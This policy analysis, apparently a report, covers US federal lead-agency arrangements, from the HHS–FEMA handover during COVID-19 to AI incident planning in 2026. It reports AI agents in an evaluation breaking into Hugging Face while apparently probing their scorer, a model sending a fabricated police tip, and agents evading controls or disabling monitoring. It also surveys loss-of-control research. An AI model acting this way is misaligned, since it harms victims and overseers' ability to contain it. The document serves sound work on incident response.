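Before 2020, no biological incident had received a nationwide Stafford Act declaration. The CDC led the federal response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which killed about 12,500 people in the United States. HHS concluded from that pandemic, and from the later Ebola and Zika outbreaks, that the country needed to prepare better for incidents that FEMA doesn't lead. In 2019, HHS organised a series of exercises to practise for such an incident.

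### The Crimson Contagion exercise

The last and largest of these exercises, Crimson Contagion, ran from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario, in which tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it. The first US case appears in Chicago. The government has stockpiled H7N9 vaccine, but it doesn't match the new strain and can serve only as a first, priming dose.

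The exercise began 47 days after the first US case in the scenario, with infections rising across the country. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

Senior officials had agreed beforehand that HHS would lead with FEMA's support, but agencies understood this in two ways. Some thought HHS was the only lead. Others thought HHS led the health and medical work while FEMA led the response to everything else. During the exercise they followed the second interpretation, and it caused a lot of confusion:

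- HHS and FEMA both sent briefings to the White House, so it was unclear which ones were official.
- The two agencies tracked the pandemic in different software, which made it harder to maintain a shared picture of events.
- States didn't know where to send information and requests, or how the CDC's role differed from that of the HHS office in charge of emergency response.
- At an emergency White House meeting, officials were still unsure which agency was in the lead and which one would be giving them tasks.

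HHS traced much of this to presidential directives. Presidential Policy Directive 44 let HHS lead but gave it no way to assign work to other agencies or pay them for it. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 still made the Secretary of Homeland Security the federal coordinator. An official could therefore have cited a directive to support either agency as the lead.

Funding was the other large problem. Participants estimated that manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS warned that extra money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. HHS suggested a $10 billion contingency fund. It also recommended that HHS and FEMA revise the biological annex to specify how the government should organise itself when FEMA isn't the lead agency.

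HHS had an obvious interest in concluding that it needed more money and authority, but it was writing before COVID-19, so it wasn't excusing a failure that had already happened. It thought the president could declare a Stafford Act emergency for a pandemic, but made the important mistake of expecting him to do so state by state rather than for the whole country. The final report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed US case, so there was almost no time to act on it.

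### From HHS to FEMA

President Trump set up the White House Coronavirus Task Force on 29 January 2020. Two days later the health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency. Azar chaired the task force until 26 February, when Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. HHS was still the lead agency, but it now worked under a White House body that the existing plans did not provide for.

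Planners from HHS and FEMA adapted a 2018 pandemic plan to the new virus and issued it on 13 March, with HHS as the lead and FEMA helping to coordinate. The same day, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act and announced that HHS would stay in the lead.

FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), the agency's assessment of its own work, notes that the lead-agency role in Directive 44 doesn't apply to operations under the Stafford Act. The directive also doesn't specify what happens to an existing lead agency once the president makes a declaration. After the declaration for COVID-19, HHS was still in charge according to the president, but the directive behind that arrangement arguably no longer applied.

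This arrangement lasted five days. On 18 March, Trump and Pence told Peter Gaynor, the head of FEMA, that his agency would lead the response. They told state governors by video call the next day, and HHS transferred to FEMA its eight task forces, which worked on problems such as testing, medical supplies and hospital capacity. FEMA, created in 1979, had never led the response to a national pandemic before.

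On 20 March, FEMA and HHS formed a Unified Coordination Group (UCG), the first that FEMA had run at the federal interagency level. Its four members were FEMA Administrator Pete Gaynor and three HHS officials, one of them from the CDC. HHS no longer ran the overall response, but these seats and its statutory powers kept it heavily involved in the decisions.

FEMA brought its network of coordination centres, long experience of assigning work to other agencies, and access to the Disaster Relief Fund. By the end of September 2020, FEMA and its federal partners had committed about $53.8 billion to help states, tribes and territories, including $42 billion for people who had lost wages. On 15 June, the task forces returned to HHS as working groups, although FEMA's national coordination centre stayed active.

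### What the reviews found

FEMA conducted 244 interviews for its assessment and received more than 7,000 survey responses. It concluded that existing plans had not accounted for FEMA leading in a pandemic, and that this affected the agency's ability to coordinate an effective response.

Senior officials said that the lines of authority were clear, but many of their staff did not know that FEMA had taken over the lead from HHS. These staff had seen the 13 March announcement that HHS was in the lead, but had not heard about Gaynor's conversation with the president or the call with the governors.

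The task forces were particularly hard to absorb because HHS had set them up outside FEMA's usual command structure, and some did the same work as existing sections of FEMA's coordination centre. Most had one leader from each agency, but it was unclear whether the two were equals or one was the other's deputy, and staff received conflicting orders. Some leaders reported that the supply and data task forces took instructions directly from the White House, bypassing the head of the coordination centre, but senior officials remembered the centre being included.

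Defining the task forces' roles within the centre took two to three weeks. FEMA found that coordination improved as people got used to the arrangement, and judged the task forces a success overall. FEMA was assessing itself while the pandemic was still going on, so that judgement deserves some caution. Its admissions about the transfer are easier to believe because they reflect badly on its communication.

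GAO found a similar problem when work moved back to HHS. In September 2020, it recommended that HHS, together with FEMA, immediately document who would be responsible for the parts of the medical supply chain that were returning to HHS. The departments disagreed with the recommendation, citing the work they had already done to increase supplies. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programmes, partly because HHS had failed for years to establish clear roles for its partners. That failure extended well beyond the events of March 2020, which suggests that HHS would have had difficulties as a lead agency even without the transfer.

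### What changed in the 2023 annex

The 2023 annex is more explicit that HHS may not remain the overall lead. It says the president has "broad discretion" to choose a lead agency when an incident is complex enough. It lists HHS and FEMA together as lead agencies after a Stafford Act declaration, with HHS responsible for public health. FEMA may also be asked to lead without a declaration.

An appendix gives examples of how to organise the response, including one for HHS leading without a Stafford Act declaration and one for a national UCG. This is close to what HHS had asked for after Crimson Contagion, though FEMA describes the examples as illustrations rather than requirements. The annex also suggests when to scale down a national UCG, such as when it has met its original goals or the agencies agree they no longer need it.

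Some of the old uncertainty remains. The annex's firmest rule on sharing the lead requires HHS to begin leading jointly with FEMA "immediately" after a declaration. But that rule is written for large incidents with little or no warning, such as an attack that spreads a pathogen over a city, and COVID-19 built up over two months. The annex's main text also has no step-by-step procedure for moving staff and unfinished work from one lead agency to another. And any incident that needs two or more departments is supposed to trigger a task force under a White House coordinator, so HHS and FEMA could again take directions from a third body.

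The annex also didn't solve the money problem, because only Congress can put money in HHS's emergency fund. In another severe pandemic, HHS would probably need FEMA's help again. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO told Congress in 2024 that the use of FEMA's services was already "unprecedented", so FEMA may have less help to give.

FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) replaced one of the blank placeholders in the 2023 edition. HHS also has its own *Response and Recovery Operational Plan* (2024), which it updated in March 2026.

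### Did the designation matter?

These events could suggest that naming a lead agency in advance achieves little, because the president can always name another. HHS had about as strong a claim to the lead as plans can give an agency, since the biological annex, the 2018 pandemic plan and the version adapted for COVID-19 all named it. Trump had also just confirmed HHS's role in public, but it lost the lead within a week.

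But the designation did affect who led at the beginning. HHS ran the response for about two months and set up the task forces that FEMA later took over. In 2009, the CDC led throughout the pandemic. The statute was also harder to set aside than the plans, because Trump could take the overall lead from HHS in a conversation, but only Congress could amend the Public Health Service Act.

Changing the lead may instead have been reasonable, and the harm may have come from the lack of rules for doing so. FEMA's findings support part of this explanation. A short written order on 18 March, telling everyone in the response who was now in charge and whom each task force reported to, would have taken very little effort and prevented some of the confusion. An AI annex would need a rule for changing the lead agency for the same reason.

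Still, a handover rule would not have fixed everything. The Crimson Contagion exercise produced much of the same confusion between HHS and FEMA, even though the lead did not change. The two agencies' authorities already overlapped, and officials disagreed about what being the lead meant.

The harm done by the transfer is also hard to measure. FEMA documented duplicated work and conflicting orders but did not estimate whether they delayed supplies or caused deaths. The shortages of masks and tests had larger causes, including worldwide demand and the lack of American manufacturing capacity, which HHS had warned about after the exercise.

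The evidence best fits a problem that began before the handover. HHS was supposed to lead the whole federal response, but it couldn't assign work to other departments and had little money to pay them. FEMA could assign work and pay for it once the president declared an emergency. That probably made a change of lead likely as the pandemic grew, although FEMA's assessment doesn't establish why the White House made the change when it did. The lack of handover rules then made the first few weeks under FEMA harder than necessary.

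## What federal plans assign for AI incidents, tested on a case from 2026

As of December 2026, no public federal document appears to name a lead agency for an incident caused by an AI system. Several agencies have narrower jobs. NIST writes guidance for AI developers, CISA collects voluntary reports from companies, and the Justice Department coordinates prosecutions. A presidential task force announced in October is supposed to recommend how the government should respond to AI threats.

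| Date | Document or body | What it assigns | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 and January 2025 | CISA's exercise and playbook | CISA receives and shares information about attacks on AI systems | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | NIST adds AI to standards for incident response | Recommendations to agencies |
| 14 May 2026 | NIST workshop | NIST plans two sets of guidance | Preparatory |
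| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Jobs in cyber defence, model testing and prosecution for several agencies | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations on AI threats and on notifying the government | Advisory |
| 16 October 2026 | Ten practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Developers prepare for, contain and report incidents in training and evaluation | Voluntary |
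| 5 November 2026 | Justice Department task force | Coordination of the department's AI cases | Internal to the department |

### CISA's playbook and the AI Action Plan

CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. Officials and company experts talked through how they would share information and work together during an attack. In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntary reporting that covers what companies should report and how CISA may share it.

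The playbook is mainly about attacks on AI systems. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, "without lawful authority", endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on any of them (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, NIST workshop slides). Stealing a copy of a company's model clearly fits this definition, but an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers may not, because those computers may have no connection with the AI system.

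In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* asked NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies to include AI in standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" that teams can carry to the scene of an incident. The plan also recommended changing CISA's playbooks for federal agencies so that an agency's security chief would consult its AI specialists during an incident.

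These were recommendations without deadlines. They show that the White House had considered AI incidents and wanted to add AI to existing doctrine instead of writing a separate plan. That is a sensible way to prepare for the theft of a model, since the people who investigate other computer intrusions can do most of the work. It is less obviously suited to an incident in which the AI system causes the damage.

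### NIST's two kinds of incident

NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 to work out what the new guidance should cover. Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories.

In the first kind of incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model, corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. NIST planned to handle these incidents by updating its existing cybersecurity practices.

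The second is harm caused by an AI system's development, use or malfunction. This includes misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon. It also includes failures that involve no criminal, such as an AI system breaking down while running critical infrastructure, or "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the task its developers intended. NIST planned separate recommendations for this category.

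The second category is very broad. Its examples include chatbots that encourage users' delusions, which would call for a completely different response than an AI agent's attack on a power company would. Raunak and Cihon suggested narrowing the category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

The working definition also requires actual harm. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to report problems before it releases any radiation. If an AI agent got past its operator's controls but a technician stopped it in time, the event might not count as an AI incident, even though it could be the best warning the government would get.

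NIST later reported on the workshop in NIST IR 8621. NIST is not a regulator, so developers can decline to follow its recommendations.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order mostly concerns cybersecurity. According to the full copy in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), part of a database of AI policy documents, it divides the work among several agencies:

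- CISA issues directives to protect civilian federal systems, and helps organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.
- The Treasury Department, consulting CISA and the NSA, sets up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities.
- The director of the NSA decides which AI models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".
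- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Most of these jobs are done before an incident. The Treasury's clearinghouse, for example, might get a weakness fixed before an AI agent could exploit it, but the order gives the Treasury no role in stopping an agent that has already broken in.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework, under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access might alert officials to a dangerous model, but an incident could happen earlier, while the developer was still training or testing it. The order explicitly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models.

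Its criminal provision is aimed at "anyone who utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. That covers a hacker who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers. It fits less well when a developer's agent attacks someone without being instructed to, because the main federal hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

The order leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, so the FBI, CISA and ODNI keep their separate roles in cyber incidents. It does not designate a lead agency for AI incidents.

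### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In an executive order of 29 September, Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

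Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks are outside advisers.

None of the four leaders runs an agency that normally manages domestic emergencies, though Clayton's office coordinates intelligence in cyber incidents and the Force is supposed to work with DHS.

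Most public information about the charter comes from press reports. Politico obtained a copy, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was genuine, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian news report of Politico's account. Under the charter, the Force is to identify how government and companies can prepare for and respond to threats to the country and its people. Its work covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply.

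Of the 2026 documents, this comes closest to an instruction to plan for AI incidents. A good response might include an annex, although the reported terms don't require one. The Force must also examine threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the risks of too much regulation, so incident planning could easily get only a few pages in its report.

The charter also covers how AI companies notify the government. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a review of how companies report breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force is to recommend improvements under existing law. According to the Hindustan Times, it will also consider whether the law should require companies to notify the government.

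The Force has 120 days to report. That period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the Force or transfer its functions to another agency, so it could become a permanent office or disappear within months.

At that meeting, the Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of AI risk: cyberattacks and the safety of critical infrastructure; biological threats and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The work on the third could produce useful advice on AI agents that escape their operators' control. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,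 2026), which cites Bloomberg's report of a White House account.

Michael has the more practical job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about incidents. This could fill a gap, but CISA already takes voluntary reports and will receive mandatory ones from many infrastructure companies under the 2022 law. A second system run from the Defense Department would need a way to pass reports to CISA and the FBI. Otherwise, a company could warn the Defense Department without the warning reaching the people able to help the victim.

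The Force's first case, according to Stan, involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. It is unclear how they could punish a company for being slow when federal law generally sets no deadline. Ferguson's position gives the warning some weight because the FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, but a lawsuit would come after the incident.

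Democrats in Congress made similar complaints about the Force. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the new role would have. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative. They have a point about emergencies, because the reported charter gives the Force work on future responses but no apparent power to run one. If another serious incident happened before February, Trump could put Clayton in charge, much as he put FEMA in charge of COVID-19, and the agencies would have to work out the details during the emergency.

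### Ten practices for AI developers

The most specific federal guidance came on 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced AI models, developed the practices with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre.

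According to ExecutiveGov, the practices cover cases in which AI agents undermine their operators' rules or safeguards without being told to. The guidance calls such a case an "SI control incident". It therefore deals directly with AI systems that cause the problem themselves, unlike the January 2025 playbook.

The ten practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer should watch for unexpected activity and shut down undesired behaviour. It should confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

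These are sensible steps. NIST based them on established cybersecurity guidance and CAISSI's own tests of advanced models, and members of a NIST industry group on AI agents commented on the draft. But a developer could ignore the practices without breaking any rule, for example because it decided that containment would delay an important training run or that notifying the government would be embarrassing.

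The guidance also covers only systems in training or evaluation, so it would not apply to a serious failure of an agent that a bank has bought and installed. Its practices are written for developers. They could help OpenAI or Anthropic organise its response, but they don't specify which federal agency would take charge after receiving the notification.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created it by memorandum on 13 October, two days before the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

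The FBI, the department's National Security Division and several other divisions each have a representative on the task force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chair it on Blanche's behalf, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

The task force has its own notification rule, which applies to prosecutors rather than AI companies. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review warns that such a process tends to slow investigations. The memorandum reduces that risk by letting prosecutors skip notification in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public safety or the possible loss of evidence. An AI agent in the middle of an attack would probably meet both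 conditions.

The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, which suits a case with a human culprit. If an AI agent acted without instructions, investigators would first have to decide whether the developer had broken any law. Weiss has said the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks and press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave, so it evidently sees some role beyond catching hackers.

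The new task force also absorbed an older one that Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, announced in January 2026. Trump had ordered that group created to challenge state AI laws in court. The department's contact point for AI threats has therefore taken over work that could weaken state rules on reporting those threats.

### Reports to California and New York

At least two states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

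The Office of Emergency Services is California's counterpart to FEMA. It manages the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and it would help prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration. California thus routes AI incident reports to its emergency managers, which the federal government does not do. The office can pass reports to federal agencies, but the law doesn't require it to.

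The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. An expensive computer intrusion that hurt nobody might not meet any of these criteria.

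New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company could then have to report the same event to California's emergency management agency and New York's financial regulator, with different deadlines, while any report to the federal government remained voluntary.

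### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first serious test of these arrangements came in July 2026, before the Force, the ten practices or the Justice Department's task force existed. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

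METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Who was told, and when

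Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by 16 July, and OpenAI knew of its agents' probable role by 20 July. It is unclear when either company told the FBI or CISA. CISA's reporting rule had not taken effect, so they had no general federal deadline to meet.

Even a finished rule might not have required the more important report, which was from OpenAI, whose agents caused the damage. The 2022 law behind the rule puts the duty to report on the company that "experiences" an incident. Hugging Face, as the victim, might have had to report if the rule covered companies like it, but OpenAI might have had to only if its own systems also suffered a qualifying incident. For an oil spill, the duty falls on the person in charge of the ship or facility that the oil came from, who can usually explain better than the victim what happened.

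California's law does apply to the source of an incident. If what OpenAI discovered on 20 July counted as a critical safety incident, the company had until 4 August to report it. No deaths or injuries are known, so the clause on deceiving the developer is probably the only one that could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct fits that clause, especially since it took place during an evaluation. The law keeps these reports out of public records, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

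Australia also learned of an intrusion into Medicare, its public health insurance system, only after a delay. A reporting rule that covered only the US government would not solve that problem unless someone in Washington also had to pass the warning on.

### Which plan applied, and who led

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 was the obvious one to apply because someone had broken into a company's computers. At first, Hugging Face had little reason to treat the attack differently from any other.

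The plan's division of work between the FBI, CISA and ODNI made sense for the first week. A foreign government might have been responsible, and Hugging Face needed to know what the intruders had accessed or changed. Other companies use the models it hosts, so tampering could have spread to many of its customers, as the malicious SolarWinds update did in 2020.

The arrangement became awkward once OpenAI identified its agents. ODNI had no foreign spy service to study. The FBI could now question a known company, but that company was also best able to stop the attack and explain it. CISA's job was to help the victim, but responders also needed to examine the systems at OpenAI, the source of the attack, and the plan has no separate lead for that work.

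NIST's two categories pose a similar problem because the event fits both. For Hugging Face, it was an attack on infrastructure that AI developers use, which belongs in the first category, while for OpenAI it was a malfunction, which belongs in the second. Separate guidance for each category could lead the two companies to follow different procedures for the same incident.

It is also unclear whether federal officials ever rated the attack a "significant" cyber incident. No Cyber Unified Coordination Group is publicly known to have formed, and the Secretary of Homeland Security appears not to have made a cyber declaration. Officials may have judged the damage too small, or they may have coordinated privately. The public record doesn't show what the FBI, CISA or the White House did in the days after the attack, or whether any of them considered itself the lead.

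Later federal attention came through investigations and policy, and neither of the two inquiries that Axios reported could have helped Hugging Face in July. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, 2026). The FTC was also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, Axios, 2026).

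### Who could order the agents stopped

OpenAI contained the agents itself. It controlled the computers they ran on and had staff who understood the evaluation. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not shut down anything at OpenAI.

The federal agencies had little power to step in quickly. CISA could only advise OpenAI. The FBI could have asked a court for a warrant, but it would first have needed to know where the agents were running. OpenAI did not find that out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A federal power to order a shutdown would probably have made little difference during the attack, because nobody knew whom to order.

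Such a power could matter more if a developer knew about an attack and refused to act, or argued that a shutdown was unnecessary. OpenAI did neither, as far as is publicly known. In August it also voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks. The ten practices would now advise a developer to confirm containment before restarting its agents, but the developer would still judge whether containment had succeeded.

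### Who told the public

On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public about the attack, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken part. OpenAI, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the fullest accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

After a reactor accident or an oil spill, a federal official would normally have spoken for the government well before that. Hugging Face's customers had to rely on the company for news of the attack, and then on OpenAI for an explanation of the cause. METR's investigation provided an outside check, but as a private organisation it can't compel a company to hand over evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have carried out an official review if DHS had not dismissed its members in January 2025.

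## What would start an AI annex, and which agency could lead

An AI annex would first have to define the incidents it covers. NIST, the NSA and CISA included one possible definition in the ten voluntary practices for developers they published in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight.

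A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This improves on NIST's working definition from May, which required actual harm. If an agent switches off a monitoring program and a technician stops it before it does anything else, that is probably a control incident, even though no harm resulted. If the agent tries to switch off the program but fails, that is probably a near miss.

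An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings (2026). For example, an agent that has a valid password and deletes a company's customer records hasn't broken into anything.

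Control incidents can also happen outside computer networks. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery, pays someone or contacts outsiders without authorisation. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The tip would presumably count as a control incident if nobody had told the model to send it.

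### What the "uninstructed" test leaves out

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This definition excludes much of what people would call an AI emergency.

If an agent breaks into a bank because criminals told it to, the agent was instructed, and the break-in is an ordinary cybercrime. An agent that obeys commands a hacker has hidden in a web page also counts as instructed, as does a model with a deliberate backdoor.

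The definition also excludes many failures in critical services. For example, a hospital's AI system that starts recommending the wrong doses is doing its assigned task badly, but it may not have breached any control. Staff might not notice for some time. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, lists "automation bias" among the dangers, in which operators rely too heavily on the system's output and fail to intervene when it is wrong.

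The narrow definition suits its original purpose of advising organisations that train and test highly capable agents. But an annex would be for federal responders and the people they help. A company under attack by an AI agent needs the same help in the first hour whether or not someone hijacked the agent. The TechRadar article, written by someone who sells security services, makes a similar and reasonable complaint on behalf of victims.

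### How researchers define an AI emergency

Researchers proposed plans for AI emergencies before the federal definition existed. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the federal government's readiness against three scenarios. In the first, an AI system escapes human control after speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign government steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. In the third, people get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. An annex limited to control incidents would cover only the first scenario.

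Much of the later work is about "loss of control", which also has several meanings. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which the system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

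The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet the October definition of a control incident. Whether it meets RAND's depends on how much damage the agents could have done. It probably doesn't meet Gruetzemacher's, because OpenAI contained the agents without anyone having to shut down a network or a power grid.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" appears in California's law, a Senate bill and a European code of practice, but that policymakers have no practical, shared understanding of what it means. Drafters of an annex would therefore have to write their own definition. Chinese authorities use a broader category, AI security incidents, which they class alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

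There is even less agreement on when an incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues described how a warning might stall inside the government if a junior official hears of a dangerous system and doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a superior who doesn't see the danger. They recommended that plans specify triggers and include simple flowcharts and contact details for AI companies and security officials.

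Gruetzemacher proposes three severity classes and divides incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, such as many trading agents reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit-breakers would cut the connection, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. In an adversarial case, the AI system is working against its overseers, so officials would authorise increasingly severe measures. In the lowest severity class, the response would be to monitor more closely and isolate particular systems. In the highest, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something even worse.

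Such measures would themselves be a disaster if officials had misjudged the cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Developers may find these useful when they study a model, but a duty officer can't observe scheming directly.

### Cause or harm as the trigger

An AI annex could apply because of an incident's cause, such as an AI agent acting without instructions, or because of its harm, such as several hospitals losing the use of their computers.

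A trigger based on cause can work before anyone gets hurt, and it points to the right experts. But the cause may be unknown. OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to TechRadar, 72 days passed before anyone detected the fabricated police tip, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its Medicare portal.

The "uninstructed" test adds further delay because investigators have to rule out hidden instructions from an attacker. They may not be able to do this by repeating the event. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of NIST's May workshop, reports that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions.

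RAND ran four exercises on this problem with current and former officials and policy analysts, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the participants role-played a White House meeting after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. In the scenario, the attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

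The participants wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would want China to help lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own.

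RAND chose that week's delay, so the exercise doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But it produced a list of "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An annex could let agencies begin those steps before they know the cause.

Harm is easier to observe, since a hospital knows when it is turning ambulances away. But a trigger based on harm would activate the annex late, and other plans already cover many of the same harms. It would also need a test of AI's involvement, and "someone used AI" would be far too broad. Attackers already use AI to automate every stage of an intrusion, according to the NSA's advice in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), so under that test the annex could soon apply to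 most cyberattacks.

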